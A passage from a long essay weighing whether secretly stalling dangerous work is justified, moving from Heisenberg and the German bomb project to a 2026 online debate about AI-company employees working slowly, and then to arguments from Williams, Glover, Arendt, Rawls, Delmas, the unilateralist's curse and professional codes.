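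Rivalry caused delay too. Wirtz said that Diebner and Walther Gerlach, who administered the research from the end of 1943, had "worked against us the whole time" and had tried to take the reactor away. Weizsäcker accused the same two men of sabotage, but neither he nor Wirtz was suggesting that they had been trying to keep a bomb from Hitler.

A private wartime note in which Heisenberg described a plan to stall the bomb would be much better evidence than later testimony, but he would have been reckless to write one. Historians therefore depend heavily on what the participants said afterwards, when it suited them to claim they had acted on conscience. On the night after Hiroshima, Weizsäcker remarked that "our strength is now the fact that we are 'un-Nazi'". The next morning he predicted that history would credit the Germans with a workable engine, which they had not built, and the Americans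 and British with a "ghastly weapon of war".

Claiming to have stalled was also dangerous. Gerlach feared that people at home would accuse the scientists of sabotage and that the scientists would not live long after returning. On 8 August, all ten men signed a statement that Germany had not appeared to have the technical means to make a bomb. They did not claim in it that they had refused on moral grounds.

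Laue, who had no war work of his own to excuse, left two different accounts of the German physicists' motives. In 1959 he wrote that the others at Farm Hall had developed a shared version of events over meals, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. In this version, they had not wanted a bomb, either because they could not finish it during the war or because they did not want one at all. Laue recalled hearing no ethical argument. But on 7 August 1945 he had written to his son that basically none of them had wanted to put such a weapon in Hitler's hands.

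In August 1945, Bagge complained in his diary that some of Germany's best physicists had not lifted "a finger" to help separate uranium-235. When he and Diebner published extracts in 1957, they edited the entries to suggest that the Germans had known a bomb was possible but had never seriously considered building one.

Robert Jungk, a journalist who had fled the Nazis, brought the story that German physicists deliberately refused to build the bomb to a wide public in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956). He later called the book an example of wishful thinking. Heisenberg had given him some encouragement. In a letter to Jungk, Heisenberg argued that under a dictatorship only people who pretend to collaborate can resist actively, since anyone who speaks out soon loses the chance to do anything. This argument is close to the general case for stalling. But Gottstein reports that Heisenberg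 also asked Jungk not to present him as having resisted Hitler, and that the Danish edition, which Bohr read, printed only the complimentary parts of the letter.

On this evidence, Heisenberg probably did not stall. He seems to have been content with a small project and in no hurry to enlarge it, perhaps partly because of private reluctance. The estimate he could honestly give his superiors was already discouraging. Nobody has shown that he deliberately slowed the work, or that Germany would have had a bomb if he had been keener.

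### Fear of a German bomb

Whatever Heisenberg intended, slow progress in Germany did not slow the Allies, because they did not know about it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might be possible, and mentioned that Weizsäcker's father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, later said that the project "was built on fear" that the enemy had the bomb or would have it first. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, thought he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working with the full support of their government until he knew for certain that they were not.

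By late 1944, when Rotblat had such knowledge, American factories were producing material for bombs, and he was almost alone in treating the news as a reason to leave. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on an atomic bomb without the German project and credible reports about it, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort if the Americans had not bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody can test this, but the people who ran the Manhattan Project described their motives in much the same way at the time and later.

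Reiche's warning shows why even a leak might not have helped. Briggs received a report that the leading German physicist was stalling, along with advice to hurry. He could not check the report, and according to Houtermans, Heisenberg would have to obey his orders in the end. After Heisenberg's visit, Bohr also believed that Germany was working on a bomb, and he later told the Allies so. In an interview that Stadt Haigerloch reproduces, Heisenberg objected to the assumption that Germany and the United States had been racing to build the first atomic bomb. He may have been right about Germany after June 1942, but the Americans continued to race for more than two years.

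If Heisenberg did hold back, whether he got the result he wanted depends on what he hoped to prevent. Germany surrendered without a bomb, so he got his wish if he wanted only to keep one from Hitler, whether or not he caused this. If he wanted nobody to have one, he failed completely, because fear of what he might be building helped persuade the Americans to build theirs.

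## The dispute over stalling at AI companies

People in and around AI companies are arguing about stalling while the work is still going on, unlike Heisenberg's defenders and critics, who have argued about his motives since the war ended. Most of the argument about AI takes place on public forums such as LessWrong, a site popular with people who worry about AI risk.

### A call to stop doing good work

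By 28 February 2026, OpenAI had made a deal with the US Department of War, and people who followed AI safety were debating whether anyone should still work there. The LessWrong post *OpenAI employees*, published at about the same time, claimed that Anthropic had wanted to keep a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's contract required human oversight only as far as the law did. It predicted that the military would declare that whatever it wanted to do was legal. OpenAI's leaders presented their terms as much the same as those Anthropic had sought, and the post called this a lie.

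Customers were cancelling their subscriptions in protest, but the post's author, an engineer, thought this would hardly matter because most of OpenAI's money came from investors, who hoped that AI would replace employees. The engineer therefore appealed to the staff, suggesting that they put in less effort and leave faults and checks to somebody else. The engineer argued that they had little to lose, since other companies would hire anyone who had worked at OpenAI. They might even win respect by saying that OpenAI had fired them for refusing to work on unethical projects.

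That last reason doesn't fit the advice. Someone who quietly does poor work hasn't refused to do anything, and if her employer dismissed her, it would be for poor work. She could truthfully say she had refused only if she had told her manager so, which is open resistance.

The post also differed from the five premises in not claiming that poor work would delay OpenAI more than resignations would. It treated poor work as a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and held that employees owed it even if a duty to resign would ask too much of them. Its critics, by contrast, thought an employee needed much less justification to leave a company than to stay and secretly work against it.

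One commenter, who also disliked Sam Altman, expected the post to convince almost nobody at OpenAI because it portrayed him so uncharitably. Another pointed out that Altman had publicly opposed the government's threat against Anthropic. The author stood by the main point but admitted writing the post quickly, and asked whether to take it down and write a better one.

Nobody in the discussion named an employee who had stalled at an AI company. The closest example was a commenter who had considered taking a job at OpenAI in order to do it badly, but decided against it. The lack of examples is weak evidence of how often people stall, since successful stallers rarely come forward.

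### Promises to an employer

Several critics objected that OpenAI's staff can leave whenever they like and earn good money elsewhere. One argued that every contract has an unwritten clause in which each side promises not to use the agreement to harm the other, and that people who ignore it become harder to deal with because everybody has to check what they are really doing. A defender of the post replied that a slowdown would be good for OpenAI's own workers. The critic answered that secretly working against people for their own good is still dishonourable.

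Another commenter argued that employees agree only to do certain work for pay, not to serve whatever the chief executive thinks the company's interests are. The commenter asked whether an excellent engineer acts dishonourably if she accepts promotion to a management job that she does less well. Presumably she doesn't, but her company offered her the promotion and can reverse it if the results are poor, while a staller's employer doesn't know about the stalling and so doesn't know there is a problem to correct.

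This narrower view also helps a staller less than it first appears to. The same commenter felt bound to finish one project that week because they had explicitly promised a manager they would. The engineer whose software holds up forty colleagues has to tell them when it will be ready. If she gives a date she does not intend to meet, she breaks an explicit promise, regardless of what her contract omits.

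The author's best answer was that OpenAI had broken its promises first. It had been founded as a philanthropic project to benefit humanity, but had then turned to profit and was now turning to weapons, so people who joined under the earlier promises had worked for it under false pretences. The critic who had written about unwritten clauses conceded that this was a legitimate point, but said that anyone proposing sabotage should set out such facts at the start. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes a similar imbalance at AI companies in general, where managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for and dismiss those who refuse.

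A company that has misled its staff has a weaker claim on their loyalty, but that is as good a reason to leave as to stall. It also doesn't justify the engineer misleading her colleagues, who plan their own work around hers and most of whom never promised her anything about OpenAI's mission.

The author also appealed to game theory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each gains by betraying in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate, and a player can protect cooperation by punishing a betrayal in the next round. On this view, the critics were asking OpenAI's employees to keep cooperating however often the company betrayed them. A commenter replied with a version of the game in which players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Each then mistakes the other's punishment for a new betrayal, and both come to feel that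 the other never stops betraying them.

Stalling also fits the model badly because punishment protects cooperation only if the other player notices it and knows how to make it stop. If OpenAI's managers think the software is late because the problem is hard, they have no reason to change their behaviour towards the military or anyone else. If staff went on strike or openly refused the work, the managers would at least know what the staff objected to and what they wanted.

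The commenter who had considered joining OpenAI to do a bad job thought it was a close call. But the commenter ruled out starting to stall in a job taken in good faith, unless there were much higher confidence that the fate of the world depended on it. If the truth came out, friends and business partners would learn that years of honest dealing offered them no protection. The commenter also expected that secretly changing sides once would make it harder to commit to anything afterwards. Someone who takes a job under false pretences at least knows from the first day which of her statements are false. The engineer joined her company in good faith, so the stricter judgement applies to her.

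### Slow work and bad work

The post asked employees to do worse work, which does not necessarily slow the work down. One commenter expected some staff to follow the advice and others to ignore it, so OpenAI's systems would become less safe without arriving any later. If an employee notices a fault and lets it pass, her team can release the software on the planned date, or earlier because nobody stops to repair it. The company loses time only if the fault later causes a failure that somebody has to fix.

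The engineer could cause delay by taking longer over her software. If she instead finished it carelessly on time, a training run might crash and waste weeks of computing. But she can't choose what a fault will do, and it might have a less obvious effect, such as corrupting the results that safety researchers rely on.

The commenters who tried to separate work-to-rule from sabotage did not solve this problem. One would have allowed employees of an evil company to use many of the office methods in the OSS's wartime manual, on the grounds that these required no outright lies. But whether a method involves a lie has little to do with whether it makes a product more dangerous, since an employee can neglect a safety check without lying.

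A comment in *OpenAI exodus*, an earlier discussion of departures from the company, argued more directly for incompetence. The commenter thought OpenAI had practically no chance of making advanced AI safe, so any added competence did harm. An incompetent company would be less likely to build anything dangerous, since doing so takes talent and a workplace free of constant politics. This position is coherent for someone who is sure that OpenAI's safety work will fail, but it still requires incompetence to stop the company before it has a dangerous system. A company careless enough to miss a serious flaw but able enough to finish the model would be worse than a competent one.

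### Whether to quit or stay

*Do you work at an AI lab?* urged employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to resign at once, saying this would prevent the catastrophe. That may be true if nearly all of them resign, but each reader can decide only for herself, so one commenter warned that a less concerned successor would replace her. The author then suggested a strike, arguing that a company would not dare to fire expensive researchers in front of the press. The commenter thought a strike might achieve something in a year or two.

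Another post of the same kind rejected the worry about successors. It compared AI researchers to people paid for each step they push a bus full of children towards a cliff. It argued that nobody gains by replacing a person who stops, because the replacement's own children will die too, so each pusher should just stop. One reply noted that this holds only if disaster is certain. A researcher who thinks the chance of disaster is one in ten may expect good pay and a good outcome, and so may her successor. Companies will therefore be able to find replacements as long as capable people disagree about the danger.

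The successor's attitude matters because employees influence each other as well as produce work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom are seriously worried. If 50 of the worried ones resign, the company loses 5 per cent of its researchers, whom it can replace, and half of the people who would have argued for caution. If those 50 had stayed and stalled instead, they would have avoided arguing very hard in order to hide the stalling, so the company would have lost much of their influence anyway.

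Opinions about staying at OpenAI shifted after the military deal, though not all in one direction. In *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026), a commenter called NickLaing thought working there was now close to indefensible, though there might once have been decent arguments for it. Another, Dicentra, thought the basic argument remained very strong, because OpenAI had a good chance of creating a superintelligence and it was therefore important that the company had a good safety team. Neither position supports stalling. A safety researcher who took Dicentra's advice and then worked badly would defeat the purpose of being there.

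Some worried employees hope to stay until they see clear signs of danger and then warn the public. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is sympathetic to this plan but argues that it is unlikely to work. AI companies know that staff may leak information and will probably share the most important facts only with senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise. An insider also gets only one chance to warn the public, and the warning has to be clear. Stalling makes it harder to get access to the important facts, because managers tend to promote people who deliver on time.

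Staying quiet also hurts people outside the company. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to AI development, met many people who told them privately that progress should stop but publicly backed milder policies to preserve their influence. They called this lying, because it predictably misled others. A commenter objected that people do not normally use the word that way, and that someone can honestly support a second-best policy. Either way, the silence made the campaigners' work harder. Others told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, when many of its members did not. A staller has to hide her views while she stalls, so she adds to the impression that hardly anyone inside wants to stop.

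Even if worried staff persuaded a company to pause openly, it might have trouble keeping its other employees. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who build the most advanced models would suddenly have little to do. They have high status and valuable knowledge, and might take both to a rival or threaten to, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. A company that foresaw this would be reluctant to pause. The proposed remedies include warning staff early, giving them other projects to move to and offering years of paid leave. One commenter added that companies should pay staff mainly in money instead of shares in future profits, because a pause would make the shares worth far less.

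Covert delay might avoid this exodus for a while, since employees won't resign over a pause they don't know about. But ambitious researchers may also leave a company whose models keep arriving late, and they could speed up a rival just as much as people who left over an open pause. *OpenAI employees* reassured its readers that they could easily find another job in the AI boom. If they lost their jobs at OpenAI and then did good work for a competitor, part of the delay they had caused would be undone.

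### A lead of seven weeks

One commenter in the thread answered the objection that slowing OpenAI would let Google DeepMind or xAI win. The commenter believed that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were far ahead of everyone else, and that the rest mostly followed them. At the time, Anthropic's conflict with the government seemed to threaten its survival. The commenter argued that if Anthropic collapsed and sabotage and departures crippled OpenAI, DeepMind would have less competition and might slow down, as its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has claimed he would like to do. The commenter compared this to barring two of the three fastest runners from a race, which they said must make the race take longer on average.

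A small model supports the comparison. Suppose that each of three companies will finish at some point in the next 24 months, that every date is equally likely, and that their dates are independent. With n companies, the average time until the first one finishes is

24 / (n + 1)

months. This is 6 months for three companies, 8 for two and 12 for one. Taking two of them out of the race would therefore double the average wait.

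But one staller cannot take a company out of the race. If she delays one of the three by 4.5 months, the average time until the first company finishes rises only from 6 months to about 7.1, because another company often finishes before hers would have. Real companies also learn from each other and buy similar chips, so their finishing dates tend to be closer together, which reduces her effect further.

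The leading companies do seem to be close together in capability. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Because a company must at least match the leading model to overtake it, a rival typically caught up with that model within about seven weeks, or 1.6 months.

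On that figure, the engineer could delay the technology by at most about 1.6 months, whether she quit or stalled, unless the rival's plans changed. At 70 per cent of her normal pace, she would use up the lead in five to six months. After that, working slowly would only help the rival.

Seven weeks is a rough estimate of the lead. Companies may hold back their best models for months, so the order of release may not match the order in which the models were built. A company could also be further ahead in the particular ability that worries the engineer than it is overall. The figure also does not measure the gap between the leading companies and the rest, which the writer of the reply was counting on. If the leaders are far ahead as a group, slowing all of them could gain a lot of time, but an engineer at one of them would have to rely on people at the others doing the same.

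### When AI writes most of the code

How much an engineer matters also depends on how much of the work people still do. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and besides writing code, somebody still has to choose the experiments and decide what the results mean.

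Automation could make the engineer easier to replace. A successor could ask an AI system to explain the software she left behind, and would need less help from the one colleague who understands it. Automation could also make her easier to catch, because a manager who wondered why her work was slow could have an AI system attempt the same task and see how long it took.

Suppose that automation makes her easier to replace, so that quitting delays the project by one month instead of 4.5, and that it raises the chance of her managers discovering her stalling from 5 to 20 per cent a month. A year's attempt at stalling then delays the project by about 2.3 months on average, which is more than twice the delay from quitting but less than half the 4.8 months that stalling caused before. In this example, automation strengthens the case for stalling over resigning but makes both less worthwhile.

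A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* estimated that fewer than a few thousand people had ever had the chance to experiment with AI on large clusters of chips, which is why companies compete for them. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a company could replace these people with computing power. It could then carry on even if no conscientious researcher would work for it, and resignations, strikes and stalling would have little effect.

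A comment on *AI safety has 12 months left* placed that change much later. The commenter thought safety researchers had never had any leverage, and that bargaining power would really shift only when AI could replace the star researchers who advance its capabilities. The commenter expected AI systems to be making the decisions by then, so any attempt to make them safe would already have succeeded or failed. If this is right, star researchers will keep their power until very late, even as automation takes it from ordinary programmers.

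Automation could also make the remaining human work more important. Suppose a software change used to take ten weeks, eight to write the code and two to review it. If AI cuts the writing to one week, the whole job takes three weeks, and review grows from a fifth of the time to two thirds. A reviewer who works at 70 per cent of normal speed needs about 2.9 weeks instead of two, which would have made the old job 9 per cent longer but makes the new one 29 per cent longer. Each reviewer can also delay a lot of work if a handful of people review as much code as hundreds used to write.

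Reviewers, like anyone in a key position, would find delay hard to hide. A company in a hurry can also give the reviews to someone else, ask an AI system to do them, or approve changes with less scrutiny, which a reviewer who fears unsafe AI would especially want to avoid.

Companies also choose who directs and reviews the work. They are likely to pick trusted senior people, many of whom own shares that would lose value if the work were delayed. As these positions become more powerful, fewer of the people in them may want to slow the work down. Someone who became worried only after her promotion would have the most scope for stalling. She would also be in a position much like Bob Peurifoy's at Sandia, and could openly withhold her approval until the company dealt with the danger.

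## Whether secret stalling can be justified

The last premise of the case for stalling is that the danger justifies the deception. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated a similar choice, in which someone takes a job he thinks is wrong because a worse person would otherwise do it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons,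 but the older man replies that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older man is making the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. This answer relies on what Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's distress at the work would hardly count, since on the utilitarian view he would have done the right thing and any guilt would be irrational. Williams argued that a strict utilitarian should give such feelings no weight, because otherwise the utilitarian would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels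 at the sight of a harmless minority.

Williams thought it would be wrong for George to accept. He argued that people build their lives around commitments, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. The utilitarian treats George's commitment as one satisfaction among many, which he should give up whenever other people's plans change the total. A stranger's ambition would then decide what George did with his life. Williams called this "an attack on his integrity", because it separates a man's actions from the convictions they should come from. He did not think integrity always settles the matter. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller called Jim can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

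Suppose George accepts the job in order to work slowly. In the original example, he only has to be less keen than his rival. Say the rival would finish a new weapon in four years, while George would take five working honestly and six if he stalled. By accepting the job, George delays the weapon by a year without lying about his work. Stalling adds only one more year, so the deception can be justified only by the value of that extra year.

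Stalling answers part of Williams's objection, because George would be acting on his commitment. But he would have to spend his working life pretending not to have it. Where he worked would also still depend on his rival, since George would have no reason to be there if nobody else wanted the job.

Williams admitted that his examples leave out other courses of action, and that critics might object to this particularly in George's case. The example also assumes that the laboratory can immediately fill the post with someone more effective, but real employers often need months to replace a specialist.

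### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He pointed out that if the argument excuses a weapons scientist, it also excuses a hired killer or a police torturer, because somebody will always take those jobs. Glover thought this excuse, which most people would reject, was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he was inclined to do.

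Glover answered that taking the job usually has side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. By refusing on principle, he also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Williams had thought George too obscure for his example to influence anybody. Glover's view may fit AI companies better, because a single resignation there can make the news.

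Glover also considered stalling. He imagined a scientist who takes the weapons job partly because he needs the money more than the other applicants, and partly because he can make the research less productive by doing just enough not to be dismissed. Glover accepted that good consequences can justify some lies, but he thought constant lying as a policy was much harder to justify. Few people can keep one part of their minds separate from the rest, so dishonesty at work may spread to other parts of the scientist's life. The scientist may also come to feel disgusted with himself, and Glover thought people generally need self-respect to act morally.

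Glover gave no evidence for these psychological claims, and some people may tolerate a double life better than others. He also conceded that side effects would not always be decisive. Someone with no influence, a large family and little chance of other work might do more good by accepting the job.

The essay also helps in judging small delays. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal a bowl of 100 beans from a different villager. They feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, the engineer can't dismiss a day's good work on a dangerous model as too small to matter, and a defender of stalling can argue that a day's delay matters too.

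But Glover treated voting differently, because a vote that does not change who wins has no effect. A delay that her task's float absorbs likewise has no effect on when the project finishes, so she would have deceived people for nothing.

### The strongest case for stalling

The strongest argument for stalling starts with the people in danger. If the engineer is right, her company is exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of death, though most have never heard of the project and none can opt out. If she knew that a colleague planned to poison a reservoir, hardly anyone would object to her lying to stop him.

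Suppose she has also tried the alternatives. Her managers have listened and carried on, the regulator has no power to stop a lawful training run, and a keen successor could start the day after she resigned. Slow work destroys nothing and injures nobody, whereas wrecking chips could start a fire, and publishing the model's design could spread the danger. She would delay the product and mislead some people about why it is late, but she would also lower the chance that a great many people die.

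If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a month's delay that cuts its chance by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. But a delay could also raise the chance by the same amount, for example by letting a careless rival win. If the engineer thinks a delay is 55 per cent likely to help and 45 per cent likely to harm, the average gain falls to 800 lives, which many people would still tell a lie to save.

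However, she should compare stalling with her best honest option, not with doing nothing. In the earlier example, stalling instead of quitting gained her only about nine days, and it would gain her no time if a rival were seven weeks behind, however large the catastrophe.

The philosopher Candice Delmas gives the fullest recent defence of covert resistance in her book *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers have argued that citizens should obey the law by appealing to principles such as the natural duty to support just institutions, the duty of fairness to do one's share in arrangements that benefit one, and the Samaritan duty to rescue people in peril when the burden is reasonable. NU Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019) describes how Delmas argues that, under unjust conditions, these same principles require people to resist, sometimes covertly. Northeastern University's *A Duty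 to Resist* lists her examples, which include illegal help for undocumented migrants, leaks of classified information and sabotage by hackers.

So Delmas would not reject stalling just because it is secret. The Samaritan duty suits the engineer best, because people can need rescuing even if nobody has treated them unjustly. But a rescuer has to know that somebody is in peril, and the engineer's colleagues dispute that anybody is. Delmas is also writing about injustice, and a company that takes a risk of disputed size is not as clearly unjust as a state that enforces slavery. According to Northeastern University, she herself holds that acting on principle is not enough to justify breaking the law.

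### Deceiving colleagues

The engineer agreed to work in good faith when she took the job. Her defender can reply that no agreement obliges a person to help cause a disaster. A hired driver who discovers that his passengers are on their way to rob a bank has no obligation to keep driving them. Williams, a critic of the utilitarian answer, also thought it was bad faith to suppose that a person's responsibilities end with her role.

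This releases the driver from his promise, but it does not by itself allow him to deceive anyone, because he can stop the car and get out. To justify pretending to be lost, he would have to show that if he got out, the robbers would reach the bank with another driver. Similarly, anyone defending the engineer's secret stalling has to show that if she quit, her successor would carry on the work.

Deceiving her colleagues is harder to justify. Unlike the bank robbers, most of them believe they are doing nothing wrong, and one of them may get the blame when she misses a deadline she knew she wouldn't meet. The defender can say that the model might kill them too, so stalling protects them along with everyone else. But they would presumably want to know the truth and decide for themselves, and she doesn't ask them because she expects them to disagree.

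Leahy and Gabe, the campaigners who accused worried AI insiders of lying, take the strictest view. They think people should be honest about grave matters even when honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. They argue, mostly on practical grounds, that people who hide their beliefs make lying more acceptable to those around them and tend to underestimate the unintended consequences. One commenter replied that no social movement would have got anywhere without some compromise. But that kind of compromise differs from secret stalling, because a campaigner who supports a second-best policy has not given anyone a false delivery date. The engineer could keep her opinion of the company to herself, as many employees do, and still tell her colleagues the truth about the software.

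### Arendt on the lesser evil

A staller also takes part in the project she thinks is dangerous. After the Second World War, many Germans who had served the Nazi state said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things. They accused those who had withdrawn from public life of caring only about their own souls. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, replied in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which The Montréal Review republished in 2023.

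Arendt conceded that the argument might have made political sense if insiders had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. But the people who used it were generally civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime needed their expert knowledge to survive. She thought that those who choose a lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The regime exploited this by introducing its measures against Jews gradually. People accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

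An engineer could deceive herself in a similar way. She might fix a serious fault because leaving it would expose her, then accept a promotion to protect her position. Each step would seem minor compared with the danger she hoped to reduce. Even René Carmille, who may have delayed the processing of Vichy's census of Jews for years, had built card files that French commanders used to put Algerian Jews in separate labour units.

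The engineer's defender can reply that Arendt was criticising people who did their jobs well, whereas a staller deliberately does less. This reply has some basis in Arendt's own writing. She wanted people to ask those who had taken part "Why did you support?" rather than why they had obeyed, because no leader can achieve anything without help. A staller who works at 70 per cent of her normal speed gives less support than she would at full speed.

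But the engineer still gives 70 per cent while stalling, when she would give nothing if she left. She can claim to be hindering the company only if it makes slower progress with her than without her. On the earlier figures, stalling helps the project more than leaving would, unless the company could replace her fairly quickly.

Arendt admired the people who refused to take part. They had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves if they did, and decided they could not. Glover was more suspicious of keeping one's hands clean, because other people may suffer for it. He retold a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which a guardian angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When she kicks away the other sinners who cling to it, shouting that the onion is hers, it breaks and she falls back in.

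To justify herself, a staller has to show that she made things better for other people. She can't claim to have avoided wrongdoing, because she works on the project and lies about it.

### Secrecy and Rawls's publicity condition

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. People who practise it give fair notice, appeal to their fellow citizens' sense of justice, and show their sincerity by accepting the legal consequences. Rawls also thought that the injustice should normally be clear and substantial, and that the protesters should have tried the usual political channels first. A staller gives no notice, appeals to nobody and tries to avoid the consequences.

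Her defender can answer that she is not attempting civil disobedience. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Duty to Resist* mentions people who helped runaway slaves escape to Canada or to American states without slavery. They had to act secretly because they wanted to prevent a wrong, not to send a message. According to Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), Delmas argues that philosophers have often treated the civil rights movement's practical choices as moral principles. Rawls was writing about nearly just societies and accepted that more militant resistance could be right elsewhere.

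Secrecy is not always wrong, but it had fewer drawbacks for people who helped runaways than it has for an engineer who stalls a dangerous technology. The helpers deceived the pursuers, and the runaway had asked to escape and could see whether the plan had worked. The engineer deceives her own colleagues on behalf of billions of people who have not asked her to, and probably nobody will ever know whether she helped them. She could record her reasons and publish them years later, but if she was wrong about the danger, it would then be too late to undo a harmful delay.

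### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefit tends to act, so the group acts too often even if every member means well.

Suppose that 20 engineers in key positions are each deciding independently whether to stall, and that stalling would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 90 per cent chance of realising this. The chance that at least one of them stalls anyway is

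1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. If they voted, and stalled only if a majority was in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in a million. To get the risk down to 10 per cent without a vote, each engineer could afford to be wrong only about once in 190 such decisions.

Real engineers read the same research and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. One of them is therefore less likely to stall when the others would not, and a majority is much less reliable than in the example. A single staller also has limited power, because she can slow only her own part of one company's work. The example still shows why being 90 per cent sure is not enough.

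Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide, for instance by discussing the question or following the majority. A staller can't easily do either. She can notice that 19 equally well-informed colleagues seem to be working normally, which is some evidence that she is mistaken. But some of them may agree with her and be afraid to say so, or may be stalling too.

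Her best reply is that companies face the same curse. If several of them could build a dangerous technology, the most optimistic one will build it, even if all the others hold back. This is a strong reason to expect companies to build such technologies too early. But preventing that requires restraining all the companies at once, perhaps through a law or an agreement. If she slows one company on her own, optimists at other companies can carry on, and she has made another decision that nobody else checked.

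### The staller's salary

Stalling also lets the engineer keep her salary, her colleagues' good opinion and perhaps shares in the company, all of which she might lose by objecting openly. Leahy and Gabe call it "lying for personal gain" when people hide their views to preserve their influence, and the engineer would also gain money.

Her defender can borrow a distinction from Glover, who warned against confusing judgement of an act with judgement of the person who does it. An operation is not wrong because the surgeon charges for it. Likewise, if stalling saves lives, it does so even if the staller is well paid.

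But the money may affect how she estimates the benefits. She is comparing several uncertain options, and one pays far better than the others, so she has a motive to overrate it. She could check this by asking herself whether she would still stay if she had to give away everything she earned beyond what she needed. If not, she is probably staying for the money. Her colleagues would also lose money if the project stopped, so she has some reason to discount their confidence that it is safe.

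### If anyone sure of their cause may stall

Suppose an official who tests AI models for a government thinks his agency is too cautious. He believes that advanced AI will cure diseases and that thousands of people die for every month it is delayed. If the engineer's certainty about her cause justifies deceiving her employer, his certainty also justifies withholding a report that a model is dangerous. The same reasoning would allow a member of a company's safety team to neglect safety tests. The engineer relies on these people to do their jobs honestly.

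The engineer might reply that stalling is permissible only when the danger is real. The philosopher David Lyons, whom Glover discusses, argued that "what if everyone did that?" is a useful question only if "that" is described in full. If everyone stalled projects that really would cause a catastrophe, the results would be good. But people can only apply the rule based on what they believe, and the official would say that his own delay saves lives. The engineer needs a rule that she and the official could apply to each other's evidence and reach the same answer.

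Glover was prepared to accept a morality under which people should sometimes act secretly, provided that it justifies deception only rarely. He quoted the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that a utilitarian who believes secrecy can make an act right should generally keep that belief secret too. If this belief spread, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, people would use specious arguments to excuse terrible behaviour. Keeping the belief secret is an awkward solution for stalling, because nobody could then debate when stalling was allowed.

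Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same. If a company catches a staller and starts watching everyone, its honest employees may feel less loyal, and more of them may start to deceive it. A single undiscovered case would not start such a spiral, but widespread acceptance that stalling is permissible might.

### What codes and the law require

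Professional codes require engineers and computing professionals to report dangers they see. Under the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If somebody overrules her judgement in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If her employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, she must also withdraw from the project. The same code requires her to be a faithful agent of her employer and to avoid deceptive acts. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code requires members to report signs of danger, and states that they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act, but that misguided reports can do harm.

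Neither code suggests that anyone should stay and work slowly in secret. But many AI engineers belong to neither organisation. The codes are also most useful when an authority can act on a warning, and there may be none with the power to stop a lawful training run.

The legal risks depend on the country and sometimes on the state. Most private employers in California can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. Employees there also owe their employer a duty of loyalty. A company could sue a staller for its losses, but it would have to prove that she worked slowly on purpose. In New York, courts can order a "faithless servant" to return pay she earned while disloyal. Slowing down as a group is not necessarily safer. American federal law protects many strikes, but in 1950 the National Labor Relations Board decided that the Elk Lumber Company could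 lawfully dismiss workers who slowed down in protest at a pay change.

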